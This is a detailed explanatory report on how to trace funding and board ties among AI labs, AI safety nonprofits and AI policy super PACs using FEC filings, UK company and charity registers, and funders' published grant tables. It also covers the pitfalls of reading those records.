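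Money can also pass through both a donor-advised fund and a fiscal sponsor. If someone with an account at SVCF had backed Epoch AI while Rethink Priorities was Epoch AI's fiscal sponsor, the public record would have shown a grant from SVCF to Rethink Priorities. A map based on that entry would connect the two intermediaries and leave out both the donor who chose the grant and the researchers who spent it.

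Foreign foundations report to their own countries' authorities, if at all. Britain's registers are fairly informative, but some countries publish almost nothing about private donors. An American charity must list foreign gifts on Schedule B under the same rules as domestic ones, so the public copy leaves out the donor's name.

### Public First Action and its super PACs

Election law requires more disclosure of donors' names than tax law does. The Federal Election Commission (FEC) publishes the accounts of super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. A super PAC must name everyone who gives it more than $200 in a year. But if a nonprofit gives the money, the super PAC generally doesn't have to name the nonprofit's own donors.

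Two networks of super PACs focused on AI policy spent $50.7 million on congressional primaries in 2026, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and investors in the company backed Leading the Future, which favours light regulation. The rival Public First network supports tighter rules. Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First Action, the 501(c)(4) at the centre of that network. It has three affiliated super PACs. Jobs and Democracy PAC backs Democrats, Defending Our Values PAC backs Republicans, and Public First backs both.

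An election filing can give outsiders more exact evidence of a tie between a lab's staff and an advocacy group than any tax return does. Public First's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) covers April to June. Schedule A of this FEC form lists each donor's name, address, employer and occupation, with the date and amount of each gift. (The form's Schedule B lists payments out and is unrelated to the IRS Schedule B.) Eight people gave a total of $3,409,900, and smaller gifts added $250. Six of the eight worked at Anthropic and gave $3,154,900, including $1 million from its chief executive, Dario Amodei. The other two worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

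Donors' names can still become public too late for voters to consider them. Super PACs must report spending of $10,000 or more on a race within 48 hours, and spending of $1,000 or more within 24 hours in the last 20 days before the vote, according to PaidForPolitics' *Late money*. But they report their donors only in periodic filings. Groups in both parties exploit this gap, according to Political Wire's *‘Pop-Up’ Super PACs Spend Record Sums* (2026). Amodei gave his $1 million on May 4, and Public First filed the report naming him on July 15. In the same quarter, Public First transferred $3.3 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). That PAC mainly supported Alex Bores, a candidate for Congress in New York, who lost the Democratic primary on June 23.

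Later filings don't name the donors whose money came through the nonprofit, Public First Action. In April 2026, Transformer, a publication on the politics of AI, calculated in *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* that the group had passed at least $5.5 million from unidentified donors to the three super PACs. The group's only known donor, Anthropic, had given $20 million in February on condition that it not be used to influence federal elections. Transformer reasoned that if the group kept to that condition, the $5.5 million must have come from other donors. The dated payments collected in Citation Needed's *Public First* are consistent with that figure, totaling about $5.55 million between December 24, 2025, and February 24, 2026.

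Transformer's complaint was partly that Public First Action was inconsistent. The group lists "Accountability and Transparency" first among its AI policy issues, yet at the time it was the only AI-related 501(c)(4) that Transformer had found sending money to super PACs. The group replied that its general policy is not to comment on donors. Its spokesperson said it was working to raise public demand for AI safeguards in an election that opponents of regulation were trying to buy. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at Berkeley who had openly given $500,000 to the Public First super PAC, told Transformer that the arrangement "seems pretty standard". He is right, but that is a weak defense of a group that asks AI companies to disclose more than is standard.

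Later disclosures have increased the unnamed share. The figures below run to September 30, 2026, and come from Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026), which draws on FEC data, and a page in the same database, *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026).

| Super PAC | Total raised | From Public First Action | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs and Democracy PAC | $20.74 million | $15.40 million | 74% |
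| Defending Our Values PAC | $8.41 million | $7.94 million | 94% |
| Public First | $4.91 million | $1.00 million | 20% |

Public First Action had therefore given the three super PACs about $24.3 million, more than four times the April figure. Not counting transfers between them, the super PACs had raised about $29.7 million, so roughly four-fifths of their money came through Public First Action, a nonprofit that doesn't name its donors.

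That total combines entries that the tracker lists as separate donors, because the filings for two of the super PACs give the nonprofit's name both with and without "Inc". Counting only the larger entry for each super PAC would miss $5.7 million. It is also easy to overcount by including donations from the super PAC called Public First, which gives to the other two super PACs and has a name that differs from the nonprofit's by one word.

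Public First Action had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, of which only the original $20 million came from Anthropic, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). In July, Anthropic (2026) announced another $20 million and stated that the group could not use either gift to influence the election of any candidate for federal, state or local office.

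The restriction on Anthropic's money means less than it seems to, because each dollar Anthropic provides for public education leaves the group free to spend another donor's dollar on elections. Still, the group did not need Anthropic's money to fund its super PACs. Other donors had given it more than $60 million by June, well over twice what it had passed on to the super PACs by the end of September.

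These figures also count against Citation Needed's description of the network as "funded chiefly by the AI company Anthropic". Anthropic is the largest known donor, and its employees dominate the published lists, but the company had provided at most a quarter of the nonprofit's money by the end of June and at most about 40% after its second gift. Outsiders cannot identify who gave the rest, so a map of named donors would make the network look much more dependent on Anthropic than the totals support.

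Public First Action also has its own FEC filer page, *Public First Action Inc*, because it has reported electioneering communications. These are broadcast, cable or satellite ads that refer to a federal candidate shortly before an election and reach the relevant voters. Donors who gave for general purposes would not appear on the page, because FEC rules require an incorporated nonprofit to name only those who gave for the purpose of furthering such ads.

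The group's Form 990 for 2026 is due by November 2027 if the group uses the calendar year. Its Schedule B should list the amount each large donor gave, with "N/A" for the name. If Anthropic's two gifts appear as a single row of $40 million, the remaining rows would show whether the other money came from three or four very rich people or from several hundred smaller donors.

Build American AI, which Leading the Future helps fund, and Innovation Council Action, which supports the Trump administration's approach to AI policy, are also 501(c)(4)s that don't name their donors, although neither was sending money to super PACs in April. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reports that Guardrails Alliance, a group on the safety side, had raised $11.7 million between a super PAC and a 501(c)(4). That total doesn't show how much came from donors the group must name.

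### The argument over donor privacy

The leading court case on donor privacy is *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 2021. California required charities that raised money in the state to give its attorney general their full Schedule B, including donors' names. The state did not intend to publish the lists. Two conservative nonprofits sued, and the Court voted six to three to strike down the requirement for all charities.

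Chief Justice John Roberts based the majority opinion on a 1958 case in which the Court stopped Alabama from obtaining the membership lists of the NAACP, the civil rights organisation. People may be afraid to support a cause if officials can learn their names, so a government that demands them must show that the demand is narrowly designed to meet a real need. California collected tens of thousands of donor lists a year and hardly ever used them to start an investigation. Its promise of confidentiality was also weak, since it had accidentally posted nearly 2,000 of them online. The nonprofits gave evidence that they and their supporters had faced bomb threats, stalking and violence. Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued in dissent that most donors to most charities face no such risk, and that those who do could ask for an exemption.

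Donors to AI safety have some reason to share the majority's worry. Public First's election report lists each donor's mailing address and employer. One listed donor worked at OpenAI, whose president was a major funder of the opposing super PAC, so a colleague might understandably prefer to give anonymously. The administration's attacks on effective altruism give donors another reason for caution. Without evidence of actual reprisals, however, their case is weaker than the NAACP's was in 1958.

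Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million from AI developers, executives and investors to industry-affiliated super PACs and nonprofits before the 2026 midterms. The total includes money from both Anthropic and OpenAI's leaders. The Center, which campaigns for stricter election rules, argues that voters should be able to trace spending on this scale because it affects who can run for office and what they do once elected. The total is probably too low, since it can include gifts to nonprofits only when someone has revealed them.

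For charities, the argument for disclosure is mainly about independence. Someone deciding whether to trust an evaluator's report on Anthropic's models would want to know if the evaluator's largest donor held Anthropic shares. But a charity could address this concern by disclosing its large donors, or by refusing money from people with a stake in the labs, without the government publicly naming everyone who gave $5,000.

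*Bonta* gives donors much less privacy protection when their money is spent on elections. *Citizens United* (2010), which freed companies to spend on elections, also upheld disclosure rules for election advertising by eight votes to one. Donors therefore have a good case for privacy when they fund research but a weak one when their money ends up in a super PAC. Public First Action is hard to classify because it takes in both kinds of money.

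Recent versions of the DISCLOSE Act, a bill that Democrats in Congress have introduced repeatedly since 2010, would require a nonprofit that spends on elections or passes money to a super PAC to name everyone who gave it $10,000 or more. The nonprofit could leave out donors who barred it from using their gifts for elections, provided it kept that money in a separate account. Under that rule, Public First Action would have to name the donors behind its $24.3 million and could leave out only Anthropic.

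## UK company and charity registers

A Form 990 lists everyone who sat on a board during the year, but it usually doesn't give the dates they joined or left. British companies must report either change to a public register within 14 days, so researchers can often find the exact dates when two British organisations shared a director. The British records are much less informative about money, and no register has a general list of the grants an organisation received.

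### What Companies House publishes

Companies House, the government's company registrar, has a free page for every UK company. Five kinds of record on it are useful for mapping ties:

- **Officers.** The page lists past and present directors and secretaries, with the dates of appointment and resignation. For directors it also gives nationality, occupation, and month and year of birth.
- **Persons with significant control (PSCs).** Companies House's *Understanding identity verification for people with significant control (PSCs)* (2026) defines a PSC as someone who owns or controls a company. The usual test is holding more than 25% of the shares or votes, but someone who can appoint or remove directors, or otherwise influence key decisions, may also count. The register gives a range, such as "more than 25% but not more than 50%", and no exact figure.
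- **Share allotments.** A company that issues new shares must report how many it issued and at what price, but not who received them.
- **Confirmation statements.** At least once a year, a company confirms that its details are correct. A private company with shares also reports changes in its list of shareholders here, including those with far less than 25%.
- **Accounts.** A private company normally has nine months from the end of its financial year to file them.

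Each company's filing history gives both the date Companies House received a document and the date of the event the document reports. The gap can be long, and the register shows the old information until the document arrives.

### Dating an interlock

The charitable company Effective Ventures Foundation (EVF) has a sister company called Effective Ventures Limited. Finding the interlocks between them takes four steps:

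1. Look up each company by number, since names change and repeat. EVF is 07962181, and Effective Ventures Limited is 14324445.
2. Copy every director's entry from both pages, including people who have left. Leave out secretaries, who have no vote on the board.
3. Match people by name and by month and year of birth.
4. For each match, take the later of the two appointment dates as the start of the interlock and the earlier of the two resignation dates as its end. If the start falls after the end, the person never sat on both boards at once.

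Companies House's *Effective Ventures Foundation (UK)* shows that Lincoln Quirk joined EVF's board on 23 May 2023. Its *Effective Ventures Limited* shows that he joined that company's board on 7 March 2024, so he sat on both boards from that day. Claire Zabel sat on both until 28 March 2024, when she left EVF, and she left Effective Ventures Limited the next day. These dates are exact but not very informative, because the same small group ran both companies.

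Dating a tie to an American organisation is harder. The *Effective Ventures Foundation* page on LittleSis, a user-edited database of powerful people's connections, links EVF to OpenAI, the RAND Corporation, Open Philanthropy and the Centre for the Governance of AI, all through Tasha McCauley, but gives no dates. McCauley was already an OpenAI director when she joined EVF's board on 1 July 2021. She left OpenAI's board in November 2023 and EVF's on 14 March 2024, so her two board terms overlapped for about 29 months. The British register gives the day the overlap began, but OpenAI's Form 990 would show only that she served at some point in 2023.

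People who leave and return are easy to record wrongly. Nick Beckstead has two entries at EVF, one for 2012 to 2019 and one for 2021 to 2023. The heading on EVF's page gives 16 officers, but there are only 15 people. A program that used Beckstead's first appointment and last resignation would include more than two years when he wasn't a director.

### Effective Ventures Foundation

EVF's directors are Quirk, Eli Rose and Patrick Gruban. Former directors include the philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord, who joined the board when the company was formed in February 2012. EVF was called the Centre for Effective Altruism until 25 August 2022, so an older grant made under that name may have gone to this company.

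The register gives directors' occupations but not their employers. It lists Rose as a "Program Officer" and Zabel as a "Trustee", but does not show that both worked at Open Philanthropy, which was a major funder of EVF's projects, while they were on EVF's board. This is probably the most important tie on the board. LittleSis also omits it, and connects EVF to Open Philanthropy only through McCauley. Organisations' own websites are better for this. For example, the register lists Quirk only as a "Director", while Effective Ventures states on its website that he founded the money-transfer company Sendwave.

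EVF is a company limited by guarantee, so it has members instead of shareholders. Members promise to pay a small sum if the company fails, and they vote on its most important decisions. Companies House doesn't publish a list of members, so outsiders see their names only if they are also directors or PSCs.

EVF's PSC entries mostly reflect the size of its board. When MacAskill left on 21 September 2023, EVF registered the three remaining directors, Zabel, McCauley and Quirk, as PSCs from the same day. If the directors were the only members and had one vote each, this was probably because his departure raised each remaining director's share of the votes from exactly 25%, which is just below the threshold, to a third.

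The arithmetic doesn't explain every entry. EVF had five directors by 7 March 2024, so each would have had a fifth of the votes, yet it registered Rose as a PSC from that date. EVF also reported some changes late. According to its Companies House filing history, it reported McCauley's and Zabel's resignations as directors in April 2024 but did not remove them as PSCs until 29 October. PSC data downloaded that summer would still have listed two former directors as having control of the charity.

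The threshold also excludes some investors in ordinary companies. If five investors held 20% each, normally none of them would be a PSC, though their names should appear in the shareholder list.

### Google DeepMind

DeepMind Technologies Limited is the British company behind Google DeepMind. Companies House's *DeepMind Technologies Limited* lists two current directors: Kenneth Yi, an attorney with a Google address in California, and Valentine Bohan, a business executive in Dublin. Business Standard's *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (2026) names Koray Kavukcuoglu as the lab's chief, but he is not a director. The company's founders left the board on 24 January 2014, when Google took over and Yi joined. A map built from current directors would therefore leave out the people who run the lab.

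Older entries show that Jaan Tallinn, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main backer, was a DeepMind director from 23 December 2011 until Google's takeover. This is good evidence that a leading safety funder once helped to govern a lab, but it is not an interlock with the fund, which didn't exist until years later. The officer page lists his occupation as "Investor" but doesn't show whether he held DeepMind shares. Shareholder lists from those years would show this if they are complete.

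Yi also sits on the boards of DeepMind Holdings Limited and DeepMind Labs Limited, and Bohan sits on the board of DeepMind Labs. These shared directorships are all within one corporate group. Companies House lists different addresses for Yi on its *DeepMind Holdings Limited* page and its DeepMind Technologies page. Such differences can leave one person with several officer records that the register doesn't connect.

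A UK company generally registers the nearest qualifying company above it as its controller, so a foreign parent can disappear from the PSC page at Companies House when a British holding company is added between them. DeepMind's page lists Alphabet, Google's American parent, as controller until 4 November 2019 and DeepMind Holdings since then. DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* for 2024 still names Alphabet as the ultimate controlling party. Alphabet's own shareholders have to be traced through American securities filings. If a foreign parent is private, there may be no public record of its owners.

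Share allotments also need context, because the money can come from within a corporate group or from outside investors. CompTrack's *DeepMind Technologies Limited*, a page compiled from register data, shows that DeepMind issued 5.25 billion shares for £525 million on 24 October 2019. Google already owned DeepMind, so the money almost certainly came from within the group, whereas a similar entry for a start-up would suggest a large outside investment.

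DeepMind's accounts report £1,325 million in turnover for 2024, all of it from other Alphabet companies that paid for its research. They also report £3.9 million in academic donations and sponsorships, down from £14.4 million in 2023. The donations figure is the most relevant one for mapping ties between labs and researchers, but DeepMind doesn't name the recipients. The accounts also don't itemise dealings with other wholly owned Alphabet subsidiaries, which accounting rules exempt from disclosure.

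DeepMind's accounts show the cost of its staff but not a normal payroll, because other Alphabet companies employ them. OpenAI's British subsidiary is more informative. Ingham (2026), in *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*, reports that the subsidiary had an average of 110 staff, who cost £258 million, mostly in salaries and share awards.

Finding the right company can be the hardest part of using the registers. The evaluator Apollo Research, one of the main outside testers of frontier AI, checks models for deceptive behaviour. Companies House's *Apollo Research Ltd* describes a company with the same name, whose only director since April 2022 has been Elwin Robinson. The evaluator launched in 2023 under Marius Hobbhahn, so the two are almost certainly unrelated. But *Apollo Research Ltd* on the commercial data site CorpSignals combines a description of the evaluator's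 work with the other company's accounts, which show £22,000 in cash and net liabilities of £2,000. A reader who trusted the page would conclude that the evaluator was nearly insolvent.

### The Charity Commission register

Charities in England and Wales also report to their regulator, the Charity Commission. Its page *Trustees Effective Ventures Foundation* lists the same three people as Companies House, with the same appointment dates. It also has a column for other trusteeships, which can show that two charities share a trustee without matching names across records. The column is blank for all three people, but it covers only registered charities, so the blanks don't rule out a seat on an American board.

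The Charity Commission's *Charity overview Effective Ventures Foundation* gives figures for the year to June 2025. The charity had £12.1 million in income, including £11.24 million from donations and legacies, and spent £37.5 million. The page gives donations as a single total, without donors' names. It also lists 20 employees who received more than £60,000, including one in the £200,000 to £250,000 band, but doesn't name them.

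The large deficit probably arose because EVF handed over money as its projects became independent. Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity, was part of EVF until 25 August 2024. The register's description of EVF still listed Giving What We Can as a current project well over a year later.

A charity's full accounts contain more than the summary page. Charity accounting rules require a note on transactions with related parties, such as trustees, their close relatives and organisations they control. This note sometimes names a funder, but a funder is not automatically a related party because a trustee works for it. EVF could have had two Open Philanthropy employees on its board without having to list Open Philanthropy's grants in the note, though many charities would choose to mention them. The note on restricted funds (money given for a particular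 purpose) also sometimes names a funder, because charities often label a fund with its donor's name.

EVF's entry also carries a regulatory alert, probably about the inquiry the Commission opened after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. FTX's foundation had funded EVF, and a regulator's inquiry can reveal a funder like this that the charity's summary figures leave out.

| | Form 990 | UK registers |
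|---|---|---|
| Directors | Names for the year, usually without dates | Names, with exact dates of appointment and resignation |
| Pay | Named directors, officers and best-paid staff | Mostly totals or unnamed pay bands; charities name any trustees they pay |
| Grants paid | US recipients of more than $5,000 | Institutions that received large grants, in charities' accounts; companies rarely name any |
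| Donors | Names withheld | One total, with occasional names in the notes |
| Owners | Related organisations | PSCs, plus shareholders where a company has shares |
| Delay | About 6 to 13 months after the year ends | 14 days for a change of director; 9 months for company accounts and 10 for charity accounts |

British records lag because organisations have until a legal deadline to file, and some miss it. EVF's accounts for the year to June 2022 reached Companies House 14 months after the year ended.

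### Identity checks and accounts reforms

For most of its history, Companies House accepted companies' filings with few checks. The Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 gave it the power to query and remove suspect information, which it has used since March 2024. The Act also requires directors and people with significant control (PSCs) to prove who they are. These identity checks became compulsory on 18 November 2025, and existing directors had to pass them by the due date of their company's next confirmation statement.

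By 11 November 2026, 88.1% of companies had met the identity verification requirements and 11.4% were on a route to compliance or enforcement (Salvador, 2026, *Companies House starts targeted enforcement as identity checks reach 12 million appointments*). *Identity verification is making the UK's company register more trustworthy* (Companies House, 2026) reports that the checks led to more than 75,000 corrections of personal data. Companies House also plans to mark public register entries where someone missed the deadline.

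The checks make it more likely that a named director is a real person using their own name. They should also help Companies House link split records, because each verified person receives one personal code for all their roles. But the codes are not public, so outsiders still have to match names and birth months. People who left their boards before the checks began, such as Beckstead and Tallinn, don't need to verify those old entries. The checks also don't add the employer missing from Rose's entry.

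The accounts reforms have gone less far. A small company, broadly one that meets two of three limits (£15 million in turnover, £7.5 million in assets and 50 employees), can leave its profit and loss account out of the public filing, so readers see what it owns and owes but not its income. The government had planned to make small companies file profit and loss accounts from April 2028. *Companies House* (2026), an article from ICAEW, the chartered accountants' institute, explained in June that small companies would be able to keep the figures private. In October, Companies House (2026) announced that the government had paused the plan, so small companies may keep filing shortened accounts. All companies must still file in a machine-readable format from April 2028, which will make the published figures easier to collect in bulk.

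Larger companies may soon publish less. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Firms freed from ‘pen-pushing paperwork’ and costly red tape* (2026) confirms that the government plans to scrap directors' reports. DeepMind discloses an unitemised total of its academic donations in its directors' report, so even that figure could disappear.

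## Grant lists and conflict disclosures that funders publish

Several AI safety funders publish their own grant lists. These tend to appear within months, much sooner than tax returns, and often name the adviser behind a payment or the project behind a fiscal sponsor. But no law specifies what they must include, and the field's largest funder now publishes much less about each grant than it did ten years ago.

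### Coefficient Giving's databases

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, used to have one central database that gave each grant's title, recipient, focus area, amount and date. It now has a separate database for each of its funds. Most of its AI safety grants are in the Navigating Transformative AI Fund's database, but some come under a fund for global catastrophic risks in general, so tracing one recipient can mean searching several databases.

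According to Coefficient Giving's *Our Process for Publishing Grants*, each fund's database contains the "vast majority" of the grants the fund has ever made. Coefficient withholds a few grants because publicity could endanger grantees' safety or privacy, or would make the grants much less effective, especially in sensitive political or legal settings. Entries usually appear within a few months, though Coefficient sometimes waits for the grantee to announce the grant first. Some entries combine similar grants. Coefficient may also list contracts for work such as public research, so some rows may not be gifts.

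The exceptions probably matter most in AI policy. Coefficient has little reason to hide a grant for research on neural networks, but a grant for advocacy in Washington could easily count as sensitive. If so, the missing grants are concentrated in the work that critics most want to see. Coefficient's policy doesn't give the number or value of the missing grants, or specify whether "vast majority" refers to the number of grants or to the money.

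Tax returns provide a partial check on published grant lists. If the Good Ventures Foundation paid a grant that Coefficient left off its list, the foundation's Form 990-PF must still report the recipient and amount, so the grant would become public, though late.

Another problem is that one entry can combine grants to several recipients. The *AI Safety Support* page on Longterm Wiki, a site that copies funders' grant data, reproduces a Coefficient entry for research led by Owain Evans on whether AI models have situational awareness. The description covers three grants totalling $408,971, made to AI Safety Support, Effective Ventures Foundation USA and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative. But the recipient field lists only AI Safety Support, and the amount field lists about $444,000. According to a note, the funder updated the amount in September 2025, so the description probably still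 has the old total. A map built from the recipient and amount fields would omit the funder's ties to the other two recipients and overstate its funding of AI Safety Support.

### The OpenAI grant page of 2017

Until mid-2025, Open Philanthropy published a page about most of its grants, usually with a brief summary of the grantee's work. A few pages were much longer, and the best known of these explains its $30 million grant to OpenAI (Open Philanthropy, 2017). Longterm Wiki (2026) has a copy of the database entry for a more recent grant of similar size to FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit.

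| | OpenAI page, 2017 | FAR.AI entry, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount and term | $30 million over three years | $28.675 million over three years |
| Purpose | General support | Expanding the technical research team |
| Case for the grant | Several pages, including past disagreements | Not given |
| Funder's role at the recipient | A board seat and roughly weekly visits | Not given |
| Personal relationships | Shared advisers, a shared house and an engagement | Not given |

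According to the OpenAI page, Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from a partnership, not from the money. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, would join OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversee its safety and governance work. He planned to push for research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) and for more analysis of future policy problems. Open Philanthropy reasoned that if transformative AI arrived within about 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over the outcome than any group that only studied the risks. According to the page, OpenAI started the talks by asking about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded with this larger proposal.

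A short section near the end lists personal relationships. Two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Karnofsky was also engaged to Amodei's sister, Daniela.

Open Philanthropy had judged that OpenAI and DeepMind were the two labs most worth getting close to, and it based this judgement "in large part on the views of our technical advisors". Without those two sentences of disclosure, a reader would not know that at least two of the advisers worked for the recipient. The page doesn't identify which advisers gave those views, so this isn't proof that Amodei or Christiano recommended their own employer. Whether they did is a reasonable question, but an outsider who saw only a database row for the grant would not have known to ask it.

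No tax return contains everything that funders publish about their grants and conflicts of interest. OpenAI's Form 990, for example, shows Holden Karnofsky's board seat but not the reason for it. Funders' lists can also overlap. Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures both put the $30 million grant to OpenAI on their websites, with Good Ventures listing it as an award by Open Philanthropy, so anyone who copied both lists would count $60 million.

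People still criticised the grant, but the page settled the basic facts. In *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, Hoffman described it as Open Philanthropy's largest grant ever, made to buy a seat on OpenAI's board. He feared that OpenAI would draw attention and money away from organisations working directly on aligning superintelligent AI, such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Open Philanthropy agreed that the case for the grant rested on the partnership, so they disagreed only about whether the grant was wise.

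Longer grant pages also recorded doubts about grantees. In *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support* (2017), Open Philanthropy announced $3.75 million over three years for MIRI. It wrote that it had made the previous grant, $500,000 in 2016, "despite strong reservations" about MIRI's research agenda, and that it had found the technical quality of the work hard to judge. In a database without these comments, both grants look like unqualified endorsements.

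### Why the funder publishes less

Most of the loss came well before 2025. Until September 2016, Open Philanthropy wrote in depth about most of its grants. After that, it published long write-ups only in exceptional cases, including the OpenAI grant, which it chose because of the grant's size and unusual structure. Open Philanthropy's *Relationship Disclosure Policy* records that in August 2017 it generally stopped publishing disclosures of personal relationships and took most of the old ones off its website. It kept a few that people had already discussed in public or that were important for understanding a grant. The OpenAI disclosure is presumably one of these. Copies of the removed disclosures may survive in web archives.

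In the 2016 announcement, Open Philanthropy gave three main reasons for writing less:

- Its reasoning had become expensive to explain. Two blog posts on the risks of AI took their author more than 70 hours and still gave only a broad outline. General readers could not see the full case, so few of them sent useful criticism.
- Some of its causes were controversial. Opponents could use details of a grantee's plans to anticipate its next move, and staff could face harassment. Open Philanthropy gave AI risk as an example of work that could make it look alarmist to some people and overconfident about technology to others.
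- Its process had changed. Staff had once written a single document to recommend a grant internally and explain it publicly. Once other staff wrote the public version, that version became an extra cost.

Openness could also hurt grantees. In an earlier post, first published on GiveWell's blog, Open Philanthropy explained that being frank about its own results nearly always meant being frank about someone else's. Staff sometimes spent weeks or months agreeing on wording with a grantee.

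These reasons are fairly convincing for long essays, but the effort required does little to justify dropping relationship disclosures. The OpenAI disclosure took two sentences, and staff had to collect the information for internal use anyway. Privacy is a better reason, because Open Philanthropy thought some disclosures intruded on staff and grantees without good cause, and most people would not want a website to list whom they live with.

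The best reply to the funder is in that same earlier post. It argued that hardly any reader checks most of a funder's claims, but that the funder is more credible because anyone can check a claim that surprises them. Readers can't check the funder's reasoning this way if it isn't published.

Critics within effective altruism have also objected to the conflict rules themselves. They pointed out that some other foundations make staff with a conflict step aside, whereas Open Philanthropy had decision-makers weigh the relationship internally. The OpenAI grant shows why the public record matters too. The Amodeis later co-founded Anthropic, whose early investors included Dustin Moskovitz, so a family tie disclosed in one sentence in 2017 became important to anyone studying the field. Nobody could have known in 2017 which disclosures would become important, which is a good reason not to remove old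 ones.

### Reading a row of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's table

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) publishes more numbers but less reasoning than Open Philanthropy once did. In its grant rounds, evaluators called recommenders estimate how valuable each extra dollar would be to each applicant. The funder, usually Jaan Tallinn, decides how much weight to give each recommender. Software uses these inputs to suggest grant amounts, which Tallinn can adjust.

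The results for 2025 are in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*. This is the row for the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit that wrote the AI 2027 scenario:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Source | Jaan Tallinn |
| Organisation | AI Futures Project |
| Track recommendations | Main $1,530,000; Freedom $361,000; Fairness $0; Mean $144,000 |
| Total funding recommended | $2,035,000 |
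| Speculation | ($95,000) |
| Matching | {$500,000} |
| Receiving charity | AI Futures Project |
| Purpose | General support |

The source is the person expected to pay, so the tie runs from Tallinn to the AI Futures Project, with SFF as the adviser. Three of the tracks are panels of recommenders, and the fourth, "Mean", is a simulated recommender that averages all of their inputs. The four figures add up to the total.

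The total contains three kinds of money:

- **Speculation grant, $95,000.** People chosen by Tallinn or an SFF adviser can approve these during the year, before a round is over. SFF deducts the amount from the final recommendation.
- **Matching pledge, $500,000.** Tallinn pays this only if other donors give too. The AI Futures Project chose a rate of one dollar for each outside dollar and a deadline of June 30, 2026. The table doesn't show whether it raised the money.
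- **The rest, $1,440,000.** This is an ordinary recommended grant, which Tallinn still had to make. SFF warns that he might not finalise a grant if it proves too difficult or slow to arrange.

The total already includes the figures in brackets. Adding them again would give $2,630,000, which is 29% too much. Longterm Wiki's *Grant to AI Futures Project* copies the same recommendation from another SFF list, where it appears as $1,535,000 plus a $500,000 matching pledge. Both versions are correct, but readers of the second list have to add the pledge themselves.

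For some organisations, the payment can be much smaller than the recommendation. SFF recommended $548,000 for the evaluator METR, including a $428,000 matching pledge. METR would have received at most $120,000 if it had raised nothing from other donors by the end of September 2026. The Centre for the Governance of AI chose a matching rate of 25 cents per outside dollar, so it needed $2.78 million from other donors to claim its full $696,000 pledge.

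When a speculation grant is larger than the recommendation, it replaces the recommendation. For example, the Center for AI Safety has a total of $289,000 and a speculation grant of $433,911, so the correct amount for a map is $433,911, not the total or the sum of the two.

The "receiving charity" column helps separate grants for a charity's own work from grants it receives for projects it sponsors. Five rows, totaling about $2.5 million, name Lightcone Infrastructure, Inc. as the recipient, but only $1.3 million of that was for Lightcone's own work. The rest was for AI Lab Watch, Missing Measures and research by David Lorell and John Wentworth, all of which Lightcone sponsors. Someone who had only tax returns would probably think Lightcone received nearly twice as much for its own work as it did.

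The table can also identify a donor whose name US law lets the recipient keep private. For example, it lists a recommended grant of $772,000 from Tallinn to the Center for AI Safety's advocacy arm, a 501(c)(4).

### SFF's totals and the 2026 round

SFF recommended $34.33 million in 2025 but expected to distribute $34.92 million, because some speculation grants exceeded the final recommendations by a total of $0.59 million. About $9.7 million of the expected total depended on matching, including $880,000 of speculation grants. SFF's figures imply that Tallinn would have paid about $25.2 million if no organisation had met its matching conditions.

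*SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), an outside analysis of the round, counted 89 organisations and estimated that about $29.4 million went to AI. Its author sorted organisations by looking at their websites, then took the midpoint between a low estimate of $28.2 million and a high one of $30.6 million. That method seems reasonable for estimating AI's share of the total, but the count of organisations is inexact. The table has 88 rows, and two organisations, Rethink Priorities and the Agent Foundations Field Network, have two rows each. SFF warned that the list might change, and it may have changed since.

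A funder's yearly totals can cover different programmes. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* give totals that add up to $42.3 million for 2023 and $24.0 million for 2024. The 2023 figure includes $9.6 million from Lightspeed Grants, a separate programme that Jaan Tallinn asked SFF to include. The fall from 2023 to 2024 is 43% with that money and 27% without it. The Lightspeed money probably belongs in a study of Tallinn's giving, but it doesn't belong in one of SFF's process.

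The round totals do not include all grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). In 2024 SFF set up an Initiative Committee, which makes grants without applications and outside the rounds. SFF's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) recommends amounts beyond what Tallinn provided, in the hope that other donors will pay them. Adding these amounts to the main table would count money that nobody had promised.

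For 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) estimated that it would distribute $20 million to $40 million. It expected to announce the results of its main round in September and those of three themed rounds (climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement) by the end of November. As of early December, neither set of results appears to be public. The themed rounds will make SFF's 2026 total a worse measure of AI safety funding than its 2025 total.

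### Smaller funders' lists

The Long-Term Future Fund closed in 2026 after making more than 820 grants since 2017, totaling just under $35 million and averaging about $42,000, according to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*. The Transformative AI Fund will list its public grants in the same database and report private grants only in aggregate, with the first report due before the end of 2026. Readers will then know roughly how much money the database omits, which Coefficient's policy doesn't reveal.

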